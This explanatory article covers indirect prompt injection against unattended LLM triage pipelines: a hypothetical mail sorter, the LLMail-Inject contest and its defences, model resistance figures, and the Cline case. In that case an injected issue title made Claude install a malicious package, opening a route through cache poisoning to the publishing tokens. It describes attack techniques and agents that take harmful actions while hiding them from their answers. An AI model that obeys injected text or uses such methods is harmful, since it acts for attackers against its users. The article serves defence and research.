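# Indirect prompt injection against language model pipelines that run without human review

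## How an unattended language model pipeline can be steered by what it reads

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. The attacker doesn't need access to the software. They place text worded to make the model act for them where it will read it during its ordinary work, such as in an email, a web page or a customer's complaint. This is called the injected text. The email or page around it is untrusted content, meaning text that the software has to read but whose author has no authority over the software.

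Indirect prompt injection is most serious when nobody reviews the model's output. Companies use language models for triage, which means sorting incoming items by kind, urgency or risk to decide how to handle them. Some of these systems are unattended pipelines, in which the model's output takes effect before anyone reads it, if anyone ever does.

Setting up such a pipeline no longer takes a programmer. Google's Workspace Studio, a tool for automating office work, accepts requests in plain language. In one example from its launch, a user asks for a label on every email that contains a question, and the tool builds an agent that applies it (9to5Google, 2025). Berkeley Lab's *Automatically Label Email Records Using Google Workspace Studio* shows staff at the American research laboratory how to set up a more consequential use. Google's model Gemini compares each email, as it arrives, with a written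 description of an official record and labels it if it fits.

The number of such systems is hard to estimate. In a report on customers' use of its model Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that office and administrative tasks made up 13% of the business traffic it sampled in November 2025, three percentage points more than in August. The company took this as a sign that firms were automating email management and similar routine work. These figures cover only one supplier, and the trend may not have continued. According to PPC Land, a later edition of the report found that automation in the same traffic had dropped sharply by February 2026, partly because of how Anthropic classified the work.

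### One email on its way through a mail sorter

A hypothetical company uses a language model to sort 50,000 messages a day. The model gives each message one of three labels. Messages labelled "urgent" go to whoever is on duty, those labelled "routine" go to the relevant department's ordinary queue, and those labelled "spam" go to a folder that nobody opens. A fraudster posing as a supplier sends a message asking for payment into a new bank account. The correct label is "spam", but the fraudster wants the model to choose "routine".

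The arrival of a message is enough to start the pipeline. Google's *Get started with Workspace Studio* calls the triggering event a "starter", and an incoming email is a typical one. Anyone who knows the email address can therefore make the pipeline run as often as they like, at almost no cost.

The sorter then converts the message to plain text. In most emails, this strips out formatting code that determines what appears on the recipient's screen, so visible words and words the sender hid can end up side by side with nothing to tell them apart. *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026), from the security company Barracuda, warns that language models often process an email's raw text and source code without any indication of what is invisible to the recipient, unless someone has trained or instructed them to disregard it. The campaign it describes,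 retail-themed scams in more than a million emails, used hidden text as harmless filler rather than as instructions to a model. eSecurity Planet's *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting* found that the hidden blocks contained stories, project notes and random harmless words, which made the whole message look less suspicious to some automated filters. Spammers hid text in emails before language models existed, but that text can now include instructions to the program that reads it.

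Software then assembles the prompt, the text that the model will continue. It puts the email's text after the company's written instructions for the sorter, which cover what the three labels mean, which cases are doubtful, and what form the answer should take. In Workspace Studio, the user has to add a variable, a placeholder that the system fills with the current message. Google's *Tips to use AI steps in flows* explains that without the variable, Gemini cannot tell which email a request refers to. The sorter therefore cannot label the fraudster's email unless the fraudster's words are in the prompt.

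The model continues the text, and its continuation is a single word. If the injected text has worked, the word is "routine".

An ordinary program then compares the model's one-word answer with its list of three labels, finds a match and moves the message to the accounts department's queue. The program has no information about how the model arrived at the label, so it treats a "routine" that the fraudster dictated the same way as one that the model reached by weighing the message against the company's rules.

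### Where the boundary disappears

Before the software assembles the prompt, the company's instructions and the email are separate, and it is clear who wrote which. The software then joins them into one run of text, and this kind of attack depends on that step.

Prompt injection looks like an older database problem called SQL injection. Many programs built commands in the database language SQL by pasting a visitor's entry into a half-written command, so a visitor who typed a fragment of SQL into a form could make the database carry it out. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command with a gap in it and the visitor's entry separately. The database engine then treats the entry as a value, whatever it contains. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C stresses that this fixes the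 underlying fault, because database engines distinguish commands from stored data and the parameterised query enforces that distinction.

A language model breaks its whole input into tokens, which are short fragments of text, and computes which token is likely to come next. As David C puts it, there is no "data" and no "instruction" under the surface, only the next token. The model therefore has no boundary between the two that could be enforced, and every earlier token can affect the result, whoever wrote it. An email sorter needs this influence because its label has to depend on the email's content. An email about a flooded server room, for example, should change the label. An attacker influences the output through email text, just as honest senders do, and needs only to influence it more strongly or in an unexpected direction.

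Developers mark untrusted text in a prompt by putting it between special characters, attaching a tag that names its source, or adding a warning that nothing in the email counts as an order. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates these as useful engineering practices that do not create a hard security boundary. The markers and warnings are also text, which the model processes along with the rest of the prompt.

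Measurements of models' internal states offer some evidence of why the markings fail. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines role tags, which chat systems use to label each stretch of text by its source, such as the user or an outside tool. The researchers trained small classifiers to recover the tag from a model's internal state, using identical passages wrapped in different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the tag's effect. They then wrapped genuine user messages in the tag for tool output, which is roughly what happens when a stranger's request sits inside an email. Across four models, the classifiers still gave the text a 76 to 88% probability of coming from the user, because the models' internal representation reflected the user-like phrasing more than the tag.

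The measure also correlated with whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent hand over a file while it summarised a web page, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the injected command registered least as user text, and 70% in the group where it registered most. Ye and colleagues ran the classifiers on models of moderate size, and larger models may distinguish the roles more clearly. Still, the result fits what attackers had found by trial and error.

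One can also state the missing boundary as a quantity. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) treats a model as a function g(s, d) of an instruction s and data d. Now take a short extra instruction x, put it first with the instruction and then with the data, and compare the outputs:

g(s + x, d) against g(s, x + d)

A model that separates instructions from data well carries out x in the first case and only processes it as text in the second, so the outputs differ a good deal and the separation score is high. If software simply joins s and d end to end, both arrangements yield the same string, s followed by x followed by d, and the score is zero whatever the model does. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes building the separation into the model's architecture, applies a test of this kind to 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. This is a sensible research programme, but it offers a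 weaker guarantee than a parameterised query, which keeps instructions and data separate for every input. If a model's separation holds only for most inputs, an attacker can search for the ones where it fails.

Some models are harder to steer than others. Marking the untrusted part of the input makes injection harder, and training helps a great deal. David C concludes that developers should treat the risk as permanent, reduce it, limit the damage it can cause, and avoid using language models where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

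### Direct and indirect injection

In September 2022 Riley Goodside published examples in which he asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate a sentence that was itself an instruction to write something else. The model followed the instruction in the sentence, even after Goodside added a warning that the sentence might contain misleading directions. The next day, Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection. He wanted a similar fix, in which instructions and data would be passed to the model separately. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already accepted the two separately and that injection still worked on it. Four days after coining the term, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat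 prompt injection". In April 2023 he wrote that separating instructions from data looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

Goodside's examples are direct prompt injection, in which the attacker is the person using the application. These attacks can do real harm, for instance by extracting confidential instructions, but only a user can carry them out. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for text that an attacker leaves in material the application will later retrieve. They demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat and against test applications built on GPT-4. They listed emails processed by an automated spam detector as a possible delivery route but did not test it. They also warned about future automated systems that would run with little oversight.

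Indirect prompt injection is the form that matters for a mail sorter, because strangers have no other way to attack it. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that one poisoned document can reach every user whose application retrieves it, so the damage no longer depends on how much work the attacker does.

Injected text can steer a model with invented facts as well as with commands. For example, a made-up record of earlier correspondence with a supplier can lead the model to the wrong conclusion. A defence that looks only for commands will miss this kind of injection.

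### A wrong label and a wrong action

When injected text succeeds in a pipeline, it produces a hijacked decision, which is a label or an action that the attacker wanted and that would otherwise have been different. It matters a great deal whether the hijacked decision is a label or an action.

A fraudster's text can only make the invented sorter choose a wrong label, because its model picks from three words. At worst, it picks the most harmful of the three for that message, and someone in accounts receives a fraudulent request that should have gone to the spam folder. This could be expensive, but the company can work out the possible consequences in advance from its list of labels.

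A pipeline can take wrong actions once its model can use tools, that is, when the model's output can send a reply, change a record, open a file or run a program. Injected text can then cause actions that run with the pipeline's permissions. Security engineers have long called this kind of program a confused deputy, meaning one that has privileges and is manipulated into using them for someone who lacks them. David C regards language models as "inherently confusable" deputies and recommends that designers assume an attacker could do anything that direct access to the same tools would allow. Brodt and colleagues compare prompt injection with SQL injection, whose damage typically stays within the database, whereas prompt injection can affect everything the application has permission to access. This is how a system for sorting software issues at the coding-tool project Cline led to the theft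 of a publishing token.

Permissions tend to be wider than the task needs because broad access is more convenient. According to Google, Gemini may by default draw on the web and on all the mail, chats, files and calendar entries that the user can open when it runs the general-purpose AI steps in Workspace Studio. Google advises users to restrict this access when the answer goes to outsiders, or to have the system save a draft that they review before sending. The advice is sound, but an unattended pipeline has no one to review the draft.

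The two outcomes overlap somewhat, since controlling a label is useful to an attacker only if something happens as a result of it. A permission that seems harmless, such as marking an email as read, can also do a lot of harm. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which one task involved an assistant that checks a mailbox for urgent messages. The attacker's goal was to use text in a marketing email to make the assistant mark a different email, about a critical contract deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. In the paper's example of a successful attack, the assistant does both and presents an unremarkable summary. Because the assistant had several messages in view at once, one sender's text could change how it handled another sender's mail. A sorter that processes each message in a fresh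 prompt, without tools, does not have that particular problem.

### When nobody reads the output

Anyone could see that Goodside's translations had gone wrong. A person who asks a chatbot for a summary and gets nonsense will question it. In an unattended pipeline, the output goes only to the next program, which accepts anything in the expected format. An odd result therefore passes unless a developer anticipated it and wrote a check for it.

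Most hijacked decisions would not look odd. The contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe required attackers, in nearly every task, to cause a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the assistant's visible answer. Out of about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, 8,648 met the conditions. Hiding the attack takes no extra effort against a sorter, because its output is one word from a list of three and has no room for a suspicious remark.

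The wrong label can then spread to other documents and systems. A Workspace Studio user can insert the model's response into a document, a spreadsheet or another request to Gemini. In the invented company, the labels might be used in the monthly statistics on fraud attempts or as examples for tuning the next version of the sorter. The later the error is corrected, the more of these places someone has to find and fix.

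Text that works on one copy of a pipeline has a good chance of working on the others, because they share a model and a set of instructions. A clerk who falls for a story, by contrast, may be warier the next day, and a colleague may not fall for it at all. Evidence from the contests suggests that the chance remains considerable even when the model and the task change. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical attack texts which between them worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), on an earlier contest, likewise describes attacks that needed only minimal changes to work on other tasks and models. An attack that works once may still fail later, because models choose among likely continuations partly at random. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same model, some failed, but this matters little to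 an attacker who can send the same email ten times.

### Twenty decisions a day

Suppose that 250 of the sorter's 50,000 daily messages are attacks, and that 8% of the attacks succeed. This share is the attack success rate. The sorter then makes 250 × 0.08 = 20 hijacked decisions a day. These figures are assumed, chosen for easy arithmetic, and no company has reported them. The harm adds up as follows:

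total harm = hijacked decisions per day × harm per decision × days until discovery

If the company discovers the problem after one day, it has 20 wrong decisions to put right. After twenty days it has 400.

The assumed 8% is high by current measurements. In the contest, the rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both 2025 models since succeeded by newer ones. Dziemian and colleagues treat those rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single attempt, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Somebody writing to a company's mail sorter usually sees neither the instructions nor the label. But the contest's rates include every failed attempt, and a real attacker would keep the text that works and drop the rest. If all 250 messages carried a text that succeeded half the time, the sorter would make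 about 125 hijacked decisions a day.

The last factor in the formula, how long the hijacking goes undiscovered, deserves as much attention as the first. At a success rate of 0.5%, the same 250 attacks produce an average of 1.25 hijacked decisions a day, compared with 20 at 8%. If they go undiscovered for twenty days, the total reaches 25, which is more than the weaker model produces in one day. A company that buys the more resistant model and stops checking can therefore end up worse off than one that keeps the weaker model and notices quickly. Hijacked decisions are hard to notice because even 20 among 50,000 is only one in 2,500.

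The formula treats every hijacked decision as equally harmful. This is reasonable for wrong labels of the same kind, since forty misfiled fraud attempts are about twice as bad as twenty. It works poorly for wrong actions, because a pipeline that holds a password or can publish software may do nearly all its damage in the first hijacked decision. Discovering the attack on the second day would then prevent little of the harm.

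## Email assistants: a public attack contest and what newer models resist

The calculation for the invented mail sorter assumed that 8% of attacks succeed. In practice, the rate depends on who writes the attacks, how often they can try, and how much they learn from each failure. The best public evidence on email comes from a contest run by a mostly Microsoft team between December 2024 and April 2025. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports 839 participants and 461,640 submitted emails, 208,095 of them distinct.

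The models attacked in the contest are long outdated, so the success rates are only of historical interest. The contest is still worth studying because the attackers knew which defences they faced and the organisers recorded the step at which each email failed.

### The simulated assistant

The organisers built an email assistant for an imaginary employee who always made the same request, such as a summary of the latest emails. Software placed the request and several emails in the prompt. The model could write an answer and also call a tool that sent email, though the employee's request never called for sending anything. Each contestant wrote the subject line and body of one incoming message, which had to make the assistant send a given word to a given address.

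On the first level, the prompt contained two emails, one of them the attacker's. On the second, it contained ten, with the attacker's in the middle. On the third and fourth, a search program picked the ten emails most relevant to the employee's question, so the attack could work only if the attacker's email was among them. On the fourth level, the outgoing message also had to include a profit forecast stolen from someone else's email.

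Contestants had some advantages over a real outside attacker. They knew in general how each defence worked and faced no penalty for failed attempts. After every submission, a web page showed them whether the email reached the model, whether it escaped detection, whether the model called the tool, and whether the address and content were right. But they never saw the model's answer, its instructions or the exact name of the tool.

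The imaginary employee would eventually have read the summary, but the assistant sent messages without asking anyone first, as an unattended pipeline would.

### What each defence stopped

The contest used Phi-3-medium, an open model from Microsoft, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model trained to put its developer's instructions ahead of instructions in other text. Four defences protected the models, either one at a time or all together.

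One of the four defenses, spotlighting, changes the prompt by putting random markers around the emails, replacing the spaces in them with a random string, and instructing the model not to obey text marked this way. The other three are detectors. Prompt Shield, a Microsoft product, is a classifier that judges the text alone. TaskTracker compares a language model's internal state before and after it reads the emails and flags a shift that looks like a change of task. The "LLM judge" is a second language model instructed to look for injections.

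Fewer than 1% of the roughly 371,000 submissions in the first phase met every condition. Only 4% of the roughly 180,000 emails that escaped detection made the model call the tool, compared with 19% of the 183,000 that the detectors caught. Text that pushes the model harder is evidently also easier to recognise. Some 24,400 submissions produced exactly the right tool call, and the detectors caught about seven in eight of them, even though some challenges had no detector.

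The averages don't show the large differences between the defences. The first column of figures below covers GPT-4o-mini on the fourth level and counts each team once, so that a team that submitted thousands of emails doesn't dominate the result. The second column averages over all levels of the first phase and includes only teams that eventually succeeded. For the third, the organisers reran the detectors on every first-phase email that had triggered the tool.

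| Defence | Teams that beat it | Failed tries before first success | Attacks recognised in the rerun | False alarms on 1,000 ordinary emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | 60–68% | 0% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | – | – | – |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76–95% | 4.0–5.7% |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 | 99.4% | 5.0% |
| All together | 17% | – | 99.8% | 10.0% |

The text classifier did worst because many successful attacks read like ordinary office mail. One was a chatty note from a supposed colleague who was in trouble with the boss over a forgotten confirmation. Real colleagues often write such notes, so a program that looks only at the wording has little basis for flagging them. The LLM judge did much better but cost much more to run.

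Spotlighting stopped almost every attack on Phi-3 when the prompt was long, but Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that the model could no longer make sense of the reformatted emails. A model that can't understand an email won't follow instructions injected into it either, so the result for GPT-4o-mini, which could handle the format, is more realistic.

After the first phase, the organisers updated the detectors, added defensive instructions, removed special markers from the incoming text and blocked close paraphrases of earlier attacks. In the second phase, nobody got past the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini. This is encouraging, but because the organisers made so many changes at once, it is impossible to tell which ones stopped the attacks.

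False alarms matter more in an unattended pipeline than in a contest. The organisers measured them on internal mail from Enron, the collapsed American energy company, because real business mail is full of harmless requests to send or forward something. Suppose the invented company put the LLM judge in front of its sorter. If the 250 daily attacks resembled those in the contest, the judge would catch about 248. It would also flag 5% of the 49,750 honest messages, or nearly 2,500 a day, which is about ten harmless messages for every attack. The company would lose customers' messages unless someone read the flagged mail, which would reintroduce some human review. The text classifier raised no false alarms in 1,000 emails, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 150 messages a day.

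### Old attacks on newer models

After the contest, the organisers replayed its attacks on models not used in the contest. They counted an attack as successful if the model made the unauthorised call. The attacks succeeded in 58% of cases against GPT-4o, a larger relative of the contest's model, 47% against GPT-5 mini, and 22.8% against GPT-5 set to reason at length.

Fixed test sets greatly underestimate how often attackers who adapt to a defence succeed. Meta trained its SecAlign model specifically to ignore injected instructions, and fewer than 5% of attacks on it had succeeded on earlier benchmarks, which mostly put a few stock phrases into many different scenarios. In the contest, 32% succeeded. Attacks on GPT-5 also succeeded more often in the contest than on the older tests of agents, where at most 0.2% had worked.

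Many of the attacks also worked when adapted to a different task. The organisers had a language model rewrite successful emails to try to delete calendar entries instead, and 45% of the rewritten versions worked on GPT-4o. In another test, they summarised the successful attacks as twelve families of techniques and had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks from that summary. Ninety (18%) succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and ten (2%) against GPT-5.2. Nobody revised the failed attacks or tuned the texts to the target model.

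### Training a model to treat marked text as data

Top teams in the contest often imitated the markers that separate a user's turn from the rest of a prompt. A marker that an outsider can type doesn't show who wrote the text after it. In *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*, Shbita, Hind and colleagues (2026) first fix this by reserving six tokens that ordinary text cannot produce. Software uses these tokens to wrap each instruction and each piece of data in a block with its own identifier. Another block then names the one instruction to carry out and the data to use for it. An instruction inside an email is part of the data, so the model should read it but not follow it.

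Markers alone do little, so the IBM researchers trained the behaviour into two small Granite models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, using 4.4 million examples in the new format. Some examples contained up to three competing instructions but kept the same correct answer, which penalised the models for reacting to a sentence's position or commanding tone. Another 130,000 examples had an injected command inside the data, and the correct answer did not follow it. Further rounds of training rewarded good answers in general, and a short final round covered injections in tool output.

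The comparison was with conventionally trained models from the same family. On a benchmark that plants commands in the text of simple language tasks, the attack success rate for the larger model fell from 96.3% to 0.02%. When the command arrived through a tool, the rate fell from 52.8% to 3.1%. IBM's security team then ran its own campaign with about 15,000 attack texts generated from 808 seeds. In that campaign, indirect attacks succeeded about 20% of the time against the larger model, compared with 99% for the conventional version. The 20% rate is about a thousand times the rate on the first benchmark.

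The method makes prompts 7 to 15% longer, and the larger model's average score on mathematics tests dropped from 84.1 to 79.6. Whether the gains carry over to much bigger models is unknown. In the SQL comparison, the reserved tokens give the prompt a boundary that outsiders cannot forge, but the model only tends to follow it. Shbita and colleagues therefore call this a learned behaviour rather than an enforced guarantee and want the method used as one layer among several. The method is also unlikely to help much against false evidence, which the model would still read as data.

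### Detecting injections from attention patterns

A detector can also look inside the model while it reads. To compute each new token, a language model weighs the earlier ones against each other, and it does this in hundreds of components called attention heads, each with its own weighting. Attention Tracker, a detector that other researchers published in 2025, rests on the observation that injected text draws attention away from the user's task. For each head it computes

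focus score = attention to the task / (attention to the task + attention to the data)

and then averages over a selection of heads. A low average counts as a sign of injection. Its inventors reported that the selection of heads works for any kind of text once it has been made.

Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested that claim on agents. They also built AttnDA, a variant of Attention Tracker that keeps all the attention heads and weights each one by how well it separates attacks from harmless text. They measured the probability that a detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless item, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After training on artificial examples, Attention Tracker scored 0.89 and AttnDA 0.84 on emails from the LLMail-Inject contest. On AgentDojo, a benchmark whose injections sit in long tool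 outputs, the detectors scored only 0.57 and 0.62, respectively.

Training on examples from AgentDojo raised the variant's score to 0.94 but left Attention Tracker's at 0.62. Attention Tracker assumes that attention shifts away from the task during an attack, and that assumption probably fails on AgentDojo. In one of the five models, 42% of the heads attended relatively more to the task during an attack, and Attention Tracker discards all such heads by design. A company that wants a detector of this type would therefore need examples of attacks on its own pipeline, or a very similar one, before it could rely on the result.

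The evidence is limited in places, and the AgentDojo part covers only 51 items. For the contest emails, Kawasaki and Lee had to create the harmless half of the test by having a language model rewrite each attack without the injection, and a real mailbox is far more varied. Their metric also doesn't show how many attacks a detector finds once the company limits it to a tolerable number of false alarms, which is the figure that matters for an email sorter with one attack in 200 messages. The method needs access to the model's internals, so it suits companies that run an open model themselves.

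### Resistance figures from 2026

Developers now publish much lower attack success rates for their leading models, and some state how many tries the attacker had. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the main comparison from Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which uses a benchmark of indirect prompt injection. A single attempt on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The 15-attempt figure was 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Among models from other companies, Muse Spark was the most resistant at 16.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at 20.0%.

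OpenAI has since released a stronger model, Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports an attack success rate of 8.5% for Astra within 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for Sol. The test used 1,810 attacks that the security company Gray Swan had selected from its own contests, and it covered coding, tool use and operating a computer. Anthropic's figures also come from a Gray Swan benchmark, but Sol scored 20.0% there, so the two tests cannot have been identical. The roughly fourfold gap between Astra's rate and Opus 5's is therefore not a reliable measure of how much easier Astra is to attack. Opus 5's rate was about a tenth of Sol's in Anthropic's comparison, while Astra's was about a third of Sol's in OpenAI's, which suggests that Opus 5 may be more resistant but does not establish it.

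The selected attacks came from contests held up to April 2026, months before Astra's release, so none were written to target Astra. OpenAI's internal test instead uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red. In that test, 99.79% of indirect attacks on Astra fail, and about one in 480 succeeds. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports a success rate of 3.77% for Sol. But OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so they may well resist it better than they would an unfamiliar attacker.

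A model's resistance also depends on the environment it runs in. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, from February, resisted all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time.

Software around the model can make just as much difference. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* covers Opus 4.8 in a web browser, where Anthropic's safeguards cut the attack success rate per attempt from 31.5% to 0.5%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios and attributes the near-immunity to the model as it runs in Anthropic's own software. A company that builds its own mail sorter on the same model should not count on the same protection.

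These tests look mainly for conspicuous harm, such as stolen or destroyed data and unauthorised payments. A wrong label from an email sorter is much harder to notice. A model that has learned to refuse to send a password to a stranger may be less resistant to an email written only to get the label "routine". The published attack success rates could therefore be too low for triage, though they could equally be too high because the sorter's task is narrow.

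### How repeated tries add up

Someone who sends email can keep trying. If one try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If tries are independent, an attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, and one that works 8% of the time has a 92% chance in 30. Even at 0.2%, the single-try figure for Opus 5, an attacker would have a 50% chance after about 350 emails, which is how many messages the invented company receives every ten minutes.

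The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which can be checked against several published measurements. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.6 figures are for the graphical interface without safeguards. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to the single-try rate.

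| Model | One try | Tries | Measured | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The measured rates are lower in every case, and the gap is widest where there were many tries. Rounding in the single-try figures explains part of the gap for the two newest models, but it cannot do so for the older ones.

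The most plausible explanation is that some scenarios are easier to attack than others. Suppose an average success rate of 8% comes from ten kinds of pipeline, and an attack works 80% of the time in one kind and never in the other nine. After 30 tries, the attacker has almost certainly broken into the first kind and none of the others, so the overall success rate is 10%. If the rate were 8% in all ten, the overall rate after 30 tries would be 92%. In general, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the success rate per try. This chance rises steeply at first and then flattens out as p grows, so any variation in p between scenarios makes the average chance lower than it would be if every scenario had the average p.

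This shouldn't reassure a company much, because the published average covers ten pipelines and the company runs only one. If that pipeline is easy to attack, retries will succeed far sooner than the average implies, and if it is hard to attack, they may never succeed. The company can find out which it is only by testing its own pipeline.

The contest results also suggest that the chance of success varied between tries. If tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, the number of failures before the first success would have a standard deviation about equal to its mean. Teams facing the text classifier needed 89 tries on average, but Abdelnabi and colleagues report a spread of 426, apparently a standard deviation. Some teams solved a challenge almost at once, often with a text that had already worked elsewhere, while others sent thousands of emails.

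### What the attacker gets to see

The formula can also err in the other direction. It assumes that the hundredth try is no more likely to succeed than the first, but an attacker who learns from failures will improve. The contest's web page made this learning easy by showing contestants whether their email had reached the model, triggered the tool and escaped the detector. A contestant whose email triggered the tool but set off the detector knew to keep the request and disguise it better, and one whose email escaped detection but had no effect knew to make the request more forceful.

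A stranger writing to a company's mail sorter sees much less. If the fraudster's payment request gets no reply, he can't tell whether it went to the spam folder or reached the accounts department, where a clerk ignored it. Without feedback, the attacker can only send many different texts and hope one works. How much the sender learns depends on what the company does with the label. An automatic reply that goes out only for messages labelled "urgent" reveals the label within seconds, and so does a ticket page that shows a priority. When the pipeline can send email or publish files, the attacker may learn that an attack worked by receiving the stolen data.

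An attacker who gets no feedback from the target can practise elsewhere. Attacks often carry over from one model to another, and anyone can rent a commercial model, write plausible sorting instructions and test hundreds of texts in private. The company then sees only the finished attack. A limit on messages per sender would have badly hampered the contest's teams, but because attackers can practise in private, it offers less protection than the average of 506 failed tries against the LLM judge might suggest.

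### Evidence from working mail systems

At least one widely sold product has had a serious flaw of this kind. In 2025, Microsoft registered CVE-2025-32711, an information disclosure vulnerability in its office assistant, M365 Copilot. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a poisoned email that extracts sensitive data without direct interaction with the user. Copilot's users read its answers, but this does not protect against a leak that requires no action from them.

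There is less evidence than one might expect of attackers trying to steer models through real email. In the campaign that Barracuda documented, for example, the hidden text was only padding.

One reason laboratory attacks may fail against a real assistant is that the assistant never reads them. When somebody asks about last quarter's budget, a search program selects a few messages, and a stranger's email is rarely among them. Chang and colleagues searched 11 standard document collections with ordinary questions and found that injected text never came up unless they had tuned it to do so, in which case it came up almost every time. In one test, a user asked for a summary of emails on a common subject, and a single poisoned message made a group of agents built on GPT-4o hand over login keys in more than 80% of trials.

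A mail sorter reads every message that arrives, so an attacker can skip the step that Chang and colleagues found hardest.

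## Software issues: how Cline's automatic triage led to a stolen publishing token

Many software projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where anyone with an account can file an "issue", which is a bug report or a request for a change. Some projects have a language model read each new issue, label it and reply. This is much like sorting mail, but unlike the model in the invented mail sorter, these models often have tools, so they can also take wrong actions.

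Cline, an open-source coding assistant that had reached five million installs, set up such a pipeline on 21 December 2025. Whenever somebody opened an issue, an automated GitHub job started Anthropic's model Claude, gave it access to the project's code, and had it analyse and respond to the issue. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026), written by the security researcher who found the flaw, reports that anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the job and that Claude could run shell commands, meaning more or less anything that a person at the machine's keyboard could run.

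By default, the add-on that runs Claude in GitHub jobs works only for people who are allowed to change the project's code. The second of these settings removed that restriction. On 4 December, seventeen days before Cline made this change, Daelman had warned in *PromptPwnd*, research for the security company Aikido, that doing so was extremely dangerous.

### How an issue title could reach the publishing tokens

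The job's prompt was a template with gaps for the issue's number, title and author. GitHub filled them in, so a stranger's issue title ended up among Cline's own instructions with only the word "Title" in front of it.

Khan tested the flaw on a copy of the repository, using his own Anthropic account. He wrote an issue title that looked like a technical note and asked Claude to install a helper program before continuing the triage. Claude installed it in every attempt. A software package can contain scripts that run automatically during installation, so Claude had no chance to inspect them. Whoever wrote the package could then run anything on the machine.

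The model was Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant one in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. Khan's attack still worked on it, though he doesn't say how many attempts he made. It probably worked because installing a missing tool is an ordinary step in software work, so the request looked harmless even though the package was dangerous.

An attacker who controlled the triage machine gained little from that alone. GitHub discarded the machine after each run, the job had no permission to change Cline's code, and the only secret the attacker could reach directly was the key to Cline's Anthropic account. Anyone who looked only at the triage job could reasonably have judged it fairly safe.

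The job did, however, share a cache with more important jobs. GitHub lets jobs save time by storing files they will reuse, such as libraries written by other people, in this cache. Every job on a project's main branch can read from the cache and write to it, even if the developers never set up the job to do so. According to Willison (2026), Cline's triage job and its nightly release job even used the same name for their stored libraries.

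A job cannot overwrite a file in the cache, but GitHub deletes the least recently used files when the cache is too full. An attacker who controlled the triage job could therefore fill the cache until GitHub deleted the genuine files, then save altered ones under the same names. GitHub used to delete the excess files once a day. In November 2025 it began deleting them immediately, so an attacker could replace the files in a single run.

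At about 2 a.m. UTC each night, the release job loaded the stored files, built a trial version of Cline and published it. The job held three publishing tokens, which are long passwords that let a program release software in its owner's name. Two were for the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, which distribute code-editor extensions. The third was for npm, the registry from which developers install Cline's command-line version. Any altered file that the job loaded could run with access to all three tokens.

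The tokens were for trial versions but also worked for the real ones. This was because the two marketplaces tie a token to a publisher and npm ties it to a package, and Cline used the same publisher and package for its trial and real versions.

### From the first report to the unauthorized package

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He wrote again on 8 January, messaged Cline's chief executive on 18 January, and made a last attempt on 7 February, but received only a ticket number in reply.

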